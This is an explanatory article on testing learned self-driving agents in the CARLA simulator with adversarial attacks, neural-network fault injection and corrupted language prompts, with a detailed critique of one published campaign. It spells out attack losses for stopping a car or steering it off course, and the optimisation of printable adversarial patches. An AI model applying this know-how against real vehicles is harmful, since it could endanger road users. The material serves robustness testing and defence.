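# Testing learned driving agents before deployment with attack and fault-injection campaigns

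## Learned driving agents and how they are tested in simulation

A learned driving agent turns sensor input into driving commands using a trained neural network and the controller and rules around it. Engineers can also build a driving system from separate modules that find lanes and obstacles, plan a path, and move the steering wheel and pedals. In a learned agent, a single network does most of this work, and its behaviour comes from examples, usually recordings of an expert driver. Nobody can therefore work out from the code how the agent will respond to a smeared camera image or a corrupted number inside the network, so testers have to drive it to find out. They do most of this driving in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody and they can repeat the same street, rain and traffic.

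A test campaign is a planned set of simulated runs with shared settings, measures and rules for counting failures. Testers leave the agent alone in some runs, disturb it on purpose in others, and measure how much worse it drives when disturbed.

### One step of the control loop

*Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) presents a driving agent that is simple enough to follow from input to output. Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022) used the same agent for a campaign of attacks and faults in *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*. Newer agents drive far better but run in much the same loop.

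At each simulation step, the agent receives a 384 × 160-pixel colour image from one forward-facing camera, the car's current speed, and one of four route commands: follow the lane, turn left, turn right or go straight. The network turns the image and speed into a set of heatmaps, one for each waypoint, a spot the car should reach a moment later. Each heatmap is a coarse grid of 96 × 40 cells. The average position in the heatmap, weighted by cell value, gives the waypoint's place in the camera image, and a fixed geometric transformation projects it onto the road ahead. The network has separate output layers for each command, and the agent uses only the waypoints from the current command's layers.

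Two PID controllers then convert the waypoints into movement. A PID controller is a standard feedback formula that adjusts a control according to the gap between a target and a measured value, the gap accumulated so far, and how fast the gap is changing. The speed controller's target is the average speed at which the car would pass through all the waypoints, so waypoints 2 m and half a second apart give 4 m/s, or about 14 km/h. It opens the throttle to reach that speed and brakes only when the target falls below 2 km/h. The steering controller fits a circular arc through the waypoints, picks a point on the arc and steers towards it. A point 10 m ahead and 1 m to the left gives an angle of about 6 degrees. The arc averages out errors in single waypoints, as Chen and colleagues point out, but it doesn't correct a disturbance that moves all of them in the same direction. The simulator applies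 the steering, throttle and brake, advances by one step and renders the next image.

*SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the older network with a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. The agent still takes a camera image, the speed and route information as input. It predicts one set of waypoints spaced a quarter of a second apart, for speed, and another spaced a metre apart, for the path. Two PID controllers convert these waypoints into driving commands. *SteerVLA* (2026) describes an agent of the same family that runs this cycle 20 times per simulated second. In all of these agents, a disturbance can enter at the image, the numbers inside the network, the waypoints or the final commands.

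### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

The easiest way to test a driving network is open-loop testing, which plays it recorded images and compares the path it predicts with the path the human driver took. The next image comes from the recording, whatever the network predicts. In closed-loop testing, the agent's actions determine what it receives next. If it steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from that position, and the network has to work from that image.

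From that point the error can grow. An agent that learned from a careful expert has few examples of a car in the wrong place, so its predictions there are likely to be worse. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) notes that an agent making 20 decisions a second makes 1,200 in a minute, and cites a result by Ross and Bagnell on how errors add up over such a sequence. If the agent errs at a rate ε on the situations the expert visited, its extra loss over a run of T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε, so doubling the length of the run can quadruple it. This is an upper limit, and real agents may stay well below it, but the problem persists in newer designs. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) names compounding errors as the likely cause of failures in SimLingo.

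The error can also disappear. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, observed both outcomes on 269 turns. They used three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recorded drives, not CARLA, which most of the work described here uses. When they started the car 25 m before a junction with its heading 3 degrees off, the models had generally removed the error by the time they were 10 m from the entry. When they rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entry itself, three models failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns that they otherwise passed. Only rotation to one side caused these failures, and the side depended on the model. A sideways shift of 5 cm at the same place caused a failure in 1 of 176 runs. The effect of a heading error of a few degrees can therefore change within a few metres, and a tester cannot determine from a single predicted path whether the model will correct the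 error or fail the turn.

Whether open-loop results predict closed-loop ones depends on the metric. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for seven agents and found no significant correlation between the distance from the human path and the closed-loop score. The agent with the smallest distance had the second-worst score. Seven agents are too few to rule out a relation, but they show that staying close to the human path doesn't guarantee a good closed-loop score. Scores on NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark that checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, matched closed-loop results much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight agents. NAVSIM still overstates performance, at least on turns. Four models that Gao and colleagues tested produced acceptable plans for 86–95% of NAVSIM's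 turns but passed only 9–68% of the turns in closed loop, even though the closed-loop rule was more lenient. Open-loop tests are therefore reasonable for a first screening of disturbances, but claims about how the car drives under a disturbance need closed-loop tests.

### CARLA, its routes and its driving score

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced CARLA (Car Learning to Act), an open-source simulator for training and testing driving systems. One of their reasons for using simulation was that some situations, such as a child running onto the road, are too dangerous to stage with a real car. A server simulates the world, including its physics, buildings, cars and pedestrians. A client program sends the server steering, throttle and brake commands and receives sensor readings. The client can also set the weather, time of day and traffic density. CARLA reports collisions and other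 infractions to the client, so testers do not have to infer a crash from the camera images. It separately provides the exact position of every car and pedestrian.

CARLA's *release 0.9.4* (2019) describes a synchronous mode in which the simulator waits for the client's command before it advances. An agent can therefore compute for ten seconds before a decision without using any simulated time. An attack can also take minutes to compute, so its success in this mode does not show that it would be fast enough on a moving car.

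A route is a path from a start to a destination in one of CARLA's towns. A configuration is a route together with the weather, traffic and other settings, for example a route with a single right turn, in hard rain, with 20 other vehicles and 50 pedestrians. The seed is a number that fixes the simulator's random choices, such as where those vehicles appear, but two runs with the same seed can still differ. A training seed instead fixes the random choices made while a network learns, so a different training seed produces a different agent.

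The harness, the software around the agent, places the sensors on the car, translates the route, starts the traffic, keeps time and scores the run. Many researchers use the harness of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving agents. In *PCLA*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella (2025) found this harness hard to adapt to other tests and wrote a framework that runs nine Leaderboard agents outside it. The framework returns the agent's command for each frame and leaves the tester to apply it, so the tester can easily alter the command first.

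The Leaderboard's main measure is the driving score, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines for each route as

driving score = R × P

where R is the percentage of the route that the agent completed and P is a penalty that starts at 1. Every infraction multiplies P by a factor: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. An agent that completes the whole route and hits one vehicle scores 100 × 0.60 = 60. The overall score is the mean over all routes.

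In March 2025 CARLA replaced this penalty because participants had found they could score higher by stopping partway than by risking more infractions. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines P as 1 / (1 + the sum of the coefficients of all infractions). A vehicle collision has a coefficient of 0.70, so the same drive now scores 100 / 1.70, or about 58.8. Scores from the two versions differ more as infractions add up, and they are not comparable.

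Much current research still reports scores of the older kind on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes of about 150 m each. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the dominant benchmark for closed-loop testing but criticises parts of its protocol. In *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025), an agent called TransFuser v6 scored 95 on it. Such scores depend heavily on route length. An intermediate version of the same agent scored 89 on Bench2Drive but 42 on Longest6 v2, whose routes run to about 2 km, because longer routes leave room for more infractions and each one compounds the penalty. A high score on short, clean routes also does not show how the agent drives with a damaged camera.

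### Attacks, faults and hard scenarios

An attack is a disturbance that an adversary chooses in order to make the agent drive badly. A fault is an accidental error in a sensor, the hardware or the software. A hard scenario involves neither an attack nor a fault, only difficult traffic, as when the car in front brakes suddenly or a pedestrian steps into the road.

Testers distinguish faults from attacks by cause, because the disturbances can look alike. For example, both can add noise to the camera image. A failing sensor produces random noise, and the tester wants to know how often such sensors fail and how the agent copes with typical cases. An adversary computes the noise pixel by pixel to do the most harm, so the tester asks what access to the car the adversary would need. An agent that tolerates random noise may still fail on computed noise, since random noise will seldom match the worst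 pattern.

The location of a disturbance also does not determine whether it is an attack. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe an experiment in which a printed patch beside the road made a simulated car steer towards it and crash. The patch was an attack because somebody had designed it to have that effect, even though it left the car's software and sensors untouched. Testers also use search algorithms to find traffic situations in which an agent fails. A sudden braking manoeuvre found in this way is still a hard scenario rather than an attack, however extensive the search.

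Some test sets are designed for hard scenarios. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each CARLA route that contains something unfamiliar with an ordinary route at the same location and in an equivalent traffic situation, so that the difference in driving performance reflects the unfamiliar element. Attack and fault campaigns make the same kind of comparison, but the element that changes is the attack or fault. Testers keep the rest of the configuration, including rain and dense traffic, the same in runs with and without it. If the weather varied along with the fault, they could not tell which of the two caused a crash.

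### The order of a campaign

Testers first fix the configurations, the measures and the rules for counting failures. They need to settle these rules before seeing any results, because the same drive can count as a success or a failure depending on the rules. Dosovitskiy and colleagues counted a run as successful if the car reached its goal in time, even after a collision. The later NoCrash benchmark counts any collision above a set threshold as a failure, and Piazzesi and colleagues used a version that stops the run at the first collision.

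The tester next runs the agent with nothing injected to measure how often it fails on its own. The literature on dependable computing calls these clean runs golden runs. If an agent already crashes in half of its clean runs on a route, injection can at most double its crash rate there. A tester who skipped the clean runs would blame the injection for crashes that would have happened anyway.

The testers then rerun the same configurations with the same seeds and add one attack or fault. They compare the injected runs with the clean runs for each configuration. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses this matched design on a small scale, with five agents driving ten Bench2Drive routes both clean and with heavy camera noise. The paper is mainly about a method that adapts the agent to the noise while it drives. For one agent, TransFuser++,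 the method lowered the share of noisy routes with a collision from 70% to 40%. That is a difference of three routes out of ten, which a few chance events could produce.

The last step is to repeat the runs, because scores vary even when nothing is injected. Wang and colleagues report a variation of about 5 driving-score points between seeds for one agent in CARLA. A drop of 3 points after a single pass through the routes may therefore have nothing to do with the fault. Testers run the clean set at least twice to measure this variation, and they repeat the injected runs until they can distinguish the fault's effect from it.

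## A full campaign on one agent

Piazzesi and colleagues ran a campaign small enough to follow from beginning to end. They drove one agent 120 times undisturbed and 120 times under each of four attacks, 600 runs in all, and then did a shorter series with faults injected into the agent's network. They presented the work at a computer safety conference in 2021 and posted the paper in February 2022, so the work is somewhat older than the date it is usually given.

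### The agent and the benchmark

Chen and colleagues built the agent, which is called Learning by Cheating because of how they trained it. They first trained a network that "cheats" by receiving, instead of camera images, a map with the exact positions of lanes, vehicles and pedestrians and the state of the traffic lights. They then used this network to train a second one, which drives from camera images. The first network could supply waypoints for all four route commands at every moment, including the three that the car was not following, so the second network learned more from each image. The training recordings came to about four hours of driving in one CARLA town. Chen and colleagues also blurred the training images, dropped pixels, changed colours and added random noise, so the agent was trained on poor images before anyone attacked it.

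Piazzesi and colleagues adapted their driving task from NoCrash, a CARLA benchmark introduced in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019). The agent drives between 25 pairs of start and goal positions, with no traffic, regular traffic and dense traffic, and succeeds if it reaches the goal within a time limit. Codevilla and colleagues ended each run at the first collision above the threshold because infractions are hard to count after that. For example, a car that leaves the road and then hits something could count as one infraction or two. Running a red light doesn't end the run.

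Piazzesi and colleagues removed the collision threshold and limited each run to the time a car needs to cover the route at 10 km/h, whereas Chen and colleagues give 5 km/h for NoCrash. On a 500 m route, the car has three minutes instead of six. The campaign's completion rates are therefore not comparable with published NoCrash scores. Every run ends in a completed route, a collision or a timeout, which makes the results easy to count, but a scrape against a parked car is recorded the same way as a head-on crash.

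They also fixed the seed, so that clean and injected runs would start from the same random choices.

### Where the attacks and faults enter

Piazzesi, who wrote the modified agent for a bachelor's thesis at the University of Florence and published the code, inserted the attack just before the network. The attack alters the image, and the network processes only the altered version. The camera and the controllers are unchanged, and a tester selects an attack by changing one word in the code. The controllers can still affect the outcome. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a later evaluation of agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, found that modules outside the network also affect the results of attacks.

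The four attacks come from IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library:

- HopSkipJump uses only the network's outputs, and searches for an image close to the original that still produces a wrong answer.
- Spatial Transformation rotates and shifts the whole image.
- The Basic Iterative Method changes the pixels in many small steps, each in the direction that increases the network's error, up to a set limit.
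- NewtonFool makes small changes that lower the network's confidence in its original answer.

The toolbox's attacks are designed mainly for classifiers, which assign an image to one of several classes. The driving agent's network instead produces five waypoints with two coordinates each, and the modified code flattens them into a row of ten numbers, the same format as a classifier's scores for ten classes. If the toolbox treats the coordinates as class scores, as this arrangement suggests, it counts an attack as successful once a different coordinate becomes the largest of the ten. That change may bend the path into a wall or hardly move it. The attacks in this campaign were therefore probably not searching for the most dangerous image, and an attack designed specifically to push the waypoints off the road might do more harm with an equally large change to the pixels.

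The toolbox passes only an image to the network, but the waypoints also depend on the car's speed and the route command. The modified network reads both from shared variables, so each attack works on the waypoints the agent would use at that moment.

Piazzesi and colleagues injected faults further along, in the network itself, corrupting neurons in some runs and weights in others. A neuron's output exists only while the network is processing an image, so a tester has to corrupt it during the computation. A weight is a number learned in training and stored in memory, so the tester can overwrite it before the drive begins.

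### Results of the clean runs and the attacks

The agent completed 96 of its 120 clean runs, collided in 19 and ran out of time in 5. Piazzesi and colleagues divided these runs equally among four configurations. In the worst configuration, the agent completed only 15 of 30 runs, compared with 81 of 90 across the other three. No configuration had more than two timeouts, so at least 13 of the 19 collisions happened in the worst one.

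The 20% clean failure rate is higher than the agent's designers reported, but their success rates of 85% or more in every NoCrash condition came from CARLA version 0.9.5. In dense traffic, in a town and weather that the agent had not met in training, Chen and colleagues measured 85% success on that version and 39% on version 0.9.6, which had new graphics and different pedestrian behaviour. CARLA's built-in autopilot, which gets positions directly from the simulator instead of a camera, succeeded in only 59% of runs under the same conditions on the newer version. Some clean collisions may therefore be due to the traffic or the simulator rather than the network. In the configuration with 15 clean failures, an attack could cause new failures in only the other 15 runs.

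The attacks' effects varied widely. The table shows the campaign's results alongside those from an earlier series of 12 runs per condition that Piazzesi published with the code.

| Condition | Runs completed in the campaign of Piazzesi and colleagues (of 120) | Runs completed in the earlier series by Piazzesi (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 (80%) | 12 (100%) |
| HopSkipJump | 62 (52%) | 6 (50%) |
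| Spatial Transformation | 97 (81%) | 7 (58%) |
| Basic Iterative Method | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| NewtonFool | 20 (17%) | 3 (25%) |

The Basic Iterative Method had the clearest effect. The agent completed 96 runs without it and none with it, a difference that chance variation between runs could not plausibly explain. NewtonFool reduced completions by about four-fifths and HopSkipJump by about a third. The agent's training on noisy images evidently did not protect it, since the two most harmful attacks both add small computed changes to the pixels.

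Completed runs can also include bad driving. In the earlier series, Piazzesi counted 9 red-light violations under HopSkipJump and 13 under NewtonFool, against none in the clean runs. None of these violations ended a run, so a car could cross a junction on red, miss the other traffic by luck and still count as a success. A tester who looked only at completions would underestimate both attacks.

The ranking of the attacks may partly reflect their settings, such as how far each attack can change a pixel or how many steps it can take. There is no common scale for comparing, for example, a rotation of the image with added noise. HopSkipJump may have done less harm than the Basic Iterative Method because it works without access to the inside of the network or because its settings were milder, and the campaign doesn't separate these explanations.

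### The null result for Spatial Transformation

Spatial Transformation made no visible difference. The agent completed 97 runs and collided in 18 with the attack, compared with 96 and 19 without it. The agent may tolerate rotated and shifted images, or the attack may have barely altered the images. To find out which, a tester needs to measure activation, meaning whether the disturbance changed a value that the agent uses. Piazzesi and colleagues watched videos of the runs but report no such measure.

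The four configurations had 1, 2, 0 and 2 timeouts in the clean runs, and the same counts under Spatial Transformation. This would be expected if the attack barely changed the images and the car drove nearly the same routes in the same way. The evidence is weak, because each set has only five timeouts and a blocked road could cause the same ones whatever the camera shows, but it makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

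In the earlier series, the agent completed all 12 clean runs but only 7 of 12 under Spatial Transformation, with four collisions and a timeout. Twelve runs are few, but a fall of that size also suggests that the attack can do harm in some settings or configurations. The later result therefore applies to the particular settings of its campaign and can't support a general claim that the agent withstands rotation and shifting. The agent's training gives no reason to expect that it would. Chen and colleagues rotated and shifted the maps they gave to the teacher network, but the changes they list for the camera images involve only blur, noise, missing pixels and colour.

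The attack may also have changed the waypoints, with the closed loop compensating for the change. The agent's camera image is 384 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees, so a 10-pixel shift moves objects near the centre by about 3 degrees. Suppose the agent is on a straight road, steers towards a point 10 m ahead, and places that point 3 degrees too far to the left. The car drifts left until it is about half a metre off its line. The correct point is now 3 degrees to the right, so the two angles cancel and the car continues parallel to the lane. It would probably finish the route, and the campaign's measures would show no effect, although the attack had displaced the car for the whole drive. In a narrower street or beside a parked lorry, the same displacement could cause a collision.

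Much of this could have been settled fairly easily by running the network on both the original and the altered image at each step and recording the distance between the two sets of waypoints. A distance close to zero throughout would mean that the attack never took effect and its 120 runs amount to a second set of clean runs, while a large distance would mean that the agent did drive safely on disturbed waypoints. Recording the car's distance from the lane centre would also help, because it would reveal a steady displacement that never ends in a crash.

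The sample is also small. With 120 runs on each side, and assuming the runs are independent, a true drop of roughly nine percentage points in the completion rate could go undetected by chance. The attack may have no effect, or it may make the car fail in one additional run out of twelve.

### Faults in neurons and weights

There were far fewer fault runs, with five for each configuration. Piazzesi and colleagues conclude from the whole campaign that faults in the trained network, like attacks, can cause wrong decisions and severely endanger safety. Of the faults they tried, those in weights did the least harm.

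The network's structure is a likely reason. Each neuron adds up many products of an input and a weight. In the first of the layers that build the agent's heatmaps, a single output value is the sum of at least 640 such products. Corrupting a neuron replaces the entire sum, while a moderate change to one weight alters only one product and leaves the sum nearly the same. The heatmap averaging and the fitted arc may then absorb what remains of the weight fault. This masking depends on the size of the error, because a weight that jumps to an enormous value can dominate the sum. The finding therefore applies to the weight faults that Piazzesi and colleagues injected, not to weight faults in general.

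Five runs are too few to measure anything but a drastic effect. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its clean runs, as this one did on average, and the runs are independent. It would complete three or fewer in about a quarter of sets of five clean runs, so a tester who saw three completions after injecting a fault could easily blame the fault by mistake. A tester could just as easily miss a real effect. If a fault lowered the completion rate to 60%, the agent would still complete at least four of five runs about a third of the time, and the fault would look harmless.

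Piazzesi and colleagues also report fault results for two configurations, labelled v3 and v4, without reporting any clean runs for them. These results show that the agent can fail in those configurations with a faulty neuron, but not how often it would have failed with a healthy one. The average over the other configurations cannot serve as a baseline because the clean results vary so much. The agent completed half of its clean runs in one configuration and nine-tenths in the other three combined. Thirty clean runs in each of v3 and v4 would have provided the missing baseline, adding 60 runs to a campaign that already had 600.

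### Parameters and feasibility of the attacks

Piazzesi and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the parameters they chose for the attacks, and that other values could make an attack weaker or stronger. Spatial Transformation did harm in the series with 12 runs but none later. If the parameters explain that difference, the choice of values matters in practice. A campaign that tried each attack at several strengths, rather than one, would show where the agent begins to fail.

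They also leave open whether an adversary could carry out the attacks on a real car. The code changes the image after it leaves the camera and before it reaches the network, so an adversary would have to control part of the car's software or the connection between the two. For the Basic Iterative Method and NewtonFool, the adversary would also need a copy of the network to calculate in which direction to change each pixel. Somebody with that much access might find it simpler to alter the steering command directly.

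The adversary would also have to compute a new disturbance for every image, and the agent processes images a tenth of a second apart. The zero completions under the Basic Iterative Method therefore show how badly this network drives when someone can alter its camera images at will, but not how likely it is that anyone could do so.

Piazzesi and colleagues describe their approach as easy to reproduce, and the public code lets readers check many details of the set-up. But repeating the work on another agent required modifying that agent's program in the same way. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, who cite the campaign, have since reduced some of this effort with their common framework for running Leaderboard agents.

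## Attacks to include in a campaign

All four attacks in the campaign of Piazzesi and colleagues alter the image between the camera and the network, where few adversaries could reach it. Far more people could stick a poster on a wall, drive badly in front of the car, or talk to it if it accepts spoken instructions. A test plan can therefore group its attacks by what the adversary can reach: the digital image, the physical scene, the language input of newer agents, or the behaviour of other road users.

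A threat model sets out everything the tester assumes about the adversary, including its reach. Wong, Li and colleagues specify the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*. Their adversary wants to stop the car or make it leave its lane, knows the weights of the network that processes the camera images, and can put up one printed patch in a public place. The adversary cannot change the patch later, touch the car or interfere with its other sensors.

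Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, distinguish three kinds of attack on classifiers by how much the adversary knows about the network. In a white-box attack, the adversary has the whole network, including its weights. In a score-based attack, the adversary sees the probability the network gives to each class, and in a decision-based attack, only the predicted class. An adversary with none of this access can compute an attack on a different network and try it on the real one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, note that attacks often carry over between networks, so keeping the weights secret is not a full defence.

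All of these attacks target a trained agent while it drives. Piazzesi and colleagues left out poisoning, which corrupts the training data, and extraction, which copies a network, because they wanted to test the agent's safety on the road.

### Attacks on the digital image

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the Basic Iterative Method for image classifiers, with this update rule:

X₀ = X

Xₙ₊₁ = Clip( Xₙ + α · sign(∇J(Xₙ, y)) )

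X is the original image, Xₙ is the image after n steps, and y is the correct class. J is the network's error, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class, so J grows as that probability falls. The gradient ∇J gives the rate at which J rises as each pixel value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and α is the size of the step. Clip then keeps each value within ε of the original and within the valid range. With ε = 8 and α = 1 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel value that starts at 100 can end anywhere between 92 and 108. The rule that Kurakin and colleagues used gives 10 steps for this ε.

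The limit ε sets the strength of the attack. Kurakin and colleagues kept it at 16 or below on the 0–255 pixel scale in their tests with printed images, because people see such changes as slight noise, if at all. Piazzesi and colleagues set ε to 0.2 and the step to 0.1, with up to 20 steps. If the agent's pixel values run from 0 to 1, as these settings suggest, each could change by up to 51 on the 0–255 scale. The attack that made the car turn right and leave the road at the start of every run was therefore probably much stronger than those in the printed-image tests.

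HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack, starts from a heavily altered image that the network already gets wrong. It repeatedly halves the line between this image and the original to find a point on the boundary where the network's answer flips. It then tries many small random changes around that point and uses the network's right and wrong answers to estimate the direction that leads away from the correct answer. It steps in that direction and returns to the boundary by halving again, aiming to end closer to the original each time.

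Each trial requires one run of the network. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which extends the method to networks with random outputs, gives the number of trials in round t as the starting number times √t. The campaign uses 100 starting trials and ten rounds, which comes to about 2,200 runs per image. The agent processes ten images a second, so an adversary on a moving car would need more than 22,000 runs a second.

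At each step, NewtonFool uses the gradient to find the smallest change to the image that should reduce the probability of the original class by a chosen amount. A tuning parameter, η, limits this amount. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) explains that the amount also shrinks as the probability approaches 1/K, the value it would have if all K classes were equally likely.

A spatial transformation has three parameters, an angle and two shifts, so a tester can try a grid of values and keep the worst. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tried all 775 combinations of 31 rotations of up to 30 degrees, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, with each shift limited to about 10% of the image size. This search cut the accuracy of a standard classifier on ImageNet, a large public image collection, from 76% to 31%. Searching by gradient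 worked much less well, because the error has many small peaks where the search gets stuck.

Spatial Transformation probably showed no effect in the 2022 campaign because the agent saw images that hardly differed from clean ones, rather than because it tolerates rotation. Piazzesi and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 160 degrees and shifts of up to 80%, but set the number of each to one, which left the attack a single candidate image. An image near those limits would be almost upside down, with much of the road outside the frame, and the agent could hardly have completed 97 of 120 routes on such images. Either the candidate was far milder than the limits, or the attack usually returned the original image because the candidate did not change the supposed class.

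### Replacing classes with waypoints

The 2022 code passed the agent's ten waypoint coordinates to the attacks as class scores. NewtonFool therefore treated a coordinate as a probability, and its stopping value of 1/K, or 0.1 for ten outputs, had no meaning for the car's path. To attack the driving itself, the tester has to replace the classifier's error J with a loss that measures the bad driving the adversary wants.

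Wong and colleagues define such losses for two goals. To stop the car, they minimise

A = (x₁² + y₁²) + (x₂² + y₂²) + … + (xₙ² + yₙ²)

where each pair is a waypoint's position relative to the car. The loss is small when all the waypoints lie close to the car. Suppose an agent like the one in the 2022 campaign places five waypoints 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 m ahead, half a second apart. A is then 220, and the target speed is about 14 km/h. If the attack moves the waypoints to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 m, A falls to 2.2 and the target speed to about 1.4 km/h. That is below the 2 km/h at which this agent's speed controller brakes, so the car stops.

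To steer the car off course, the attack minimises a weighted sum of two squared differences. One is between the length of the predicted path and a target speed, and the other is between the direction of the waypoints and a target steering angle. For agents that output commands directly, the stopping loss is 1 minus the braking command, and the steering loss compares speed and steering with their targets.

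With a loss of this kind the Basic Iterative Method needs only a minus sign, because the attack now tries to make A small:

Xₙ₊₁ = Clip( Xₙ − α · sign(∇A(Xₙ)) )

A grid of rotations and shifts works with any loss, since the tester only keeps the candidate with the lowest A. HopSkipJump needs a yes-or-no test in place of a class, for example whether the steering angle differs by more than 5 degrees from that on the clean image. NewtonFool depends on probabilities, so it has no obvious counterpart for waypoints. A tester can replace it with a gradient attack that uses a driving loss.

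*Off the Rails* (2026) attacks newer planners that generate their paths, and combines three losses. One pushes the planned path forward aggressively to cause collisions, one pushes it over the edge of the drivable area, and one causes abrupt braking by reducing forward progress and exaggerating changes in speed. Nobody can label the correct path for every moment of a drive, so the paper compares the attacked path with the one the planner produces from clean images.

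A low attack loss doesn't guarantee bad driving, because the controllers and rules after the network can cancel the change in the network's output. This happened with some of the steering patches that Wong and colleagues tested. The tester should therefore record the final steering, throttle and brake commands as well as the waypoints.

### Printed patches in the scene

An adversary who can't touch the car can still influence what its camera records. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images, photographed them with a phone and found that an image classifier still got a large fraction of them wrong. But they pointed the phone roughly straight at the page, whereas a moving car's camera captures a patch first from a distance, as a few pixels, and then large and at a slant.

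*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced Expectation Over Transformation, a method that optimises an adversarial design's average result over many random changes, such as changes in angle, distance and lighting, so that the design does not depend on any single view. Other researchers used the method to make the first "adversarial patch", a small picture that causes a chosen error when placed in a scene.

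Wong and colleagues optimise their patches over many views in CARLA. They drive the agent past the chosen place several times and record its camera images and the car's state. For each image, they calculate where the four corners of the patch would appear and insert the patch at the right size and slant. They randomly vary its brightness, contrast and saturation, and add noise to imitate the blur of a distant view. An optimiser then adjusts the patch to minimise the stopping or steering loss, summed over all the images. Every step from patch to waypoints is differentiable, so the gradient shows how to change each pixel. They also penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce, abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and a conspicuous appearance.

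Lighting was hard to imitate. CARLA's daylight bleaches a patch's colours, and Wong and colleagues eventually switched off the lighting effects on it. Their patch therefore looks the same in sun and shade, while the colours of a paper patch on a real wall would change, so their results probably overstate how reliably one patch would work throughout a day. Colour mattered even in this easier setting, since a patch optimised without the colour and lighting adjustments failed to stop the car.

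A patch is much more feasible than tampering with the camera's signal. A cable typically connects the camera to the car's computer, so altering the images would require severe physical hacking, as Piazzesi and colleagues point out. It would also require a computation for every frame, whereas a patch requires a single computation, which can take days, plus a printer and a public surface. Piazzesi and colleagues cite a 2019 article in *IEEE Spectrum* about three small stickers at a junction that could make Tesla's Autopilot swerve into the wrong lane. The attacker still needs the network's weights or a sufficiently similar network.

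Piazzesi and colleagues left patches out because they would have had to edit the simulator's scenery in a separate program. Wong and colleagues avoided this by using a CARLA interface that loads a new picture onto an object at runtime, without changing the agent's code. Digital attacks remain useful as a worst case, and people have hacked cars remotely, but a campaign with only digital attacks leaves out the kind of attacker a car is more likely to encounter.

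### Attacks through the language input

Agents built on vision-language models also take in a text prompt, which can contain the driving task, information about the scene and instructions from passengers. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) corrupted this text in five ways and measured the effect on the predicted path. They tested each corruption on 5,689 frames from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives, so the results are open-loop. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and recorded paths, followed by the number of frames in which the model produced no valid path.

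| Prompt | DriveVLM | OpenEMMA | RoboDriveVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.69 m | 0.95 m | 0.39 m |
| Altered characters, as after bit errors | 1.83 m; 19 invalid | 1.08 m; 58 invalid | 0.42 m; 0 invalid |
| Missing words, as after lost data packets | 0.80 m; 7 invalid | 1.06 m; 51 invalid | 1.35 m; 0 invalid |
| An added order from the driver | 0.69 m; 5 invalid | 1.08 m; 37 invalid | 0.43 m; 0 invalid |
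| Added conversation from the cabin | 0.71 m; 101 invalid | 1.06 m; 2,919 invalid | 0.44 m; 0 invalid |
| Malicious text from an attacker | 0.92 m; 673 invalid | 1.10 m; 2,490 invalid | 0.40 m; 2,916 invalid |

The malicious text hardly changed RoboDriveVLM's average error, but only because the average excludes invalid outputs. The model produced no usable path in just over half of the frames. Testers who recorded only path errors would classify this attack as harmless.

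The models were also vulnerable to different attacks. Altered characters more than doubled DriveVLM's error, which Liao and colleagues attribute to its chain of questions and answers, where an early mistake affects every later answer. RoboDriveVLM, which uses a short dialogue, handled altered characters well, but missing words more than tripled its error. Liao and colleagues rebuilt DriveVLM and OpenEMMA from the published descriptions and gave all three systems the same underlying language model, so the figures were not measured on the original versions.

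Only some of these corruptions belong in the attack part of a plan. Altered characters and missing words are faults unless somebody causes them on purpose. Conversation in the cabin and orders from the driver are ordinary use, though a hostile passenger could also give orders. The plan should state how the text in each attack reaches the model, because malicious text can do harm only if a microphone, a message or another channel feeds it into the prompt.

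In closed-loop testing, the tester must also decide how the harness responds to an invalid output. It could repeat the last command, brake, or end the run as a failure. An agent that continues blindly for two seconds is more likely to hit something than one that brakes safely, even if both produce the same number of invalid outputs.

### Hostile road users

Another driver can endanger the agent without knowing anything about its network. Cutting in is an attack if the driver means to make the agent crash, and a hard scenario if the driver is careless. Tools that search for dangerous manoeuvres can generate both, but they have to avoid crashes that no driver in the agent's place could have prevented.

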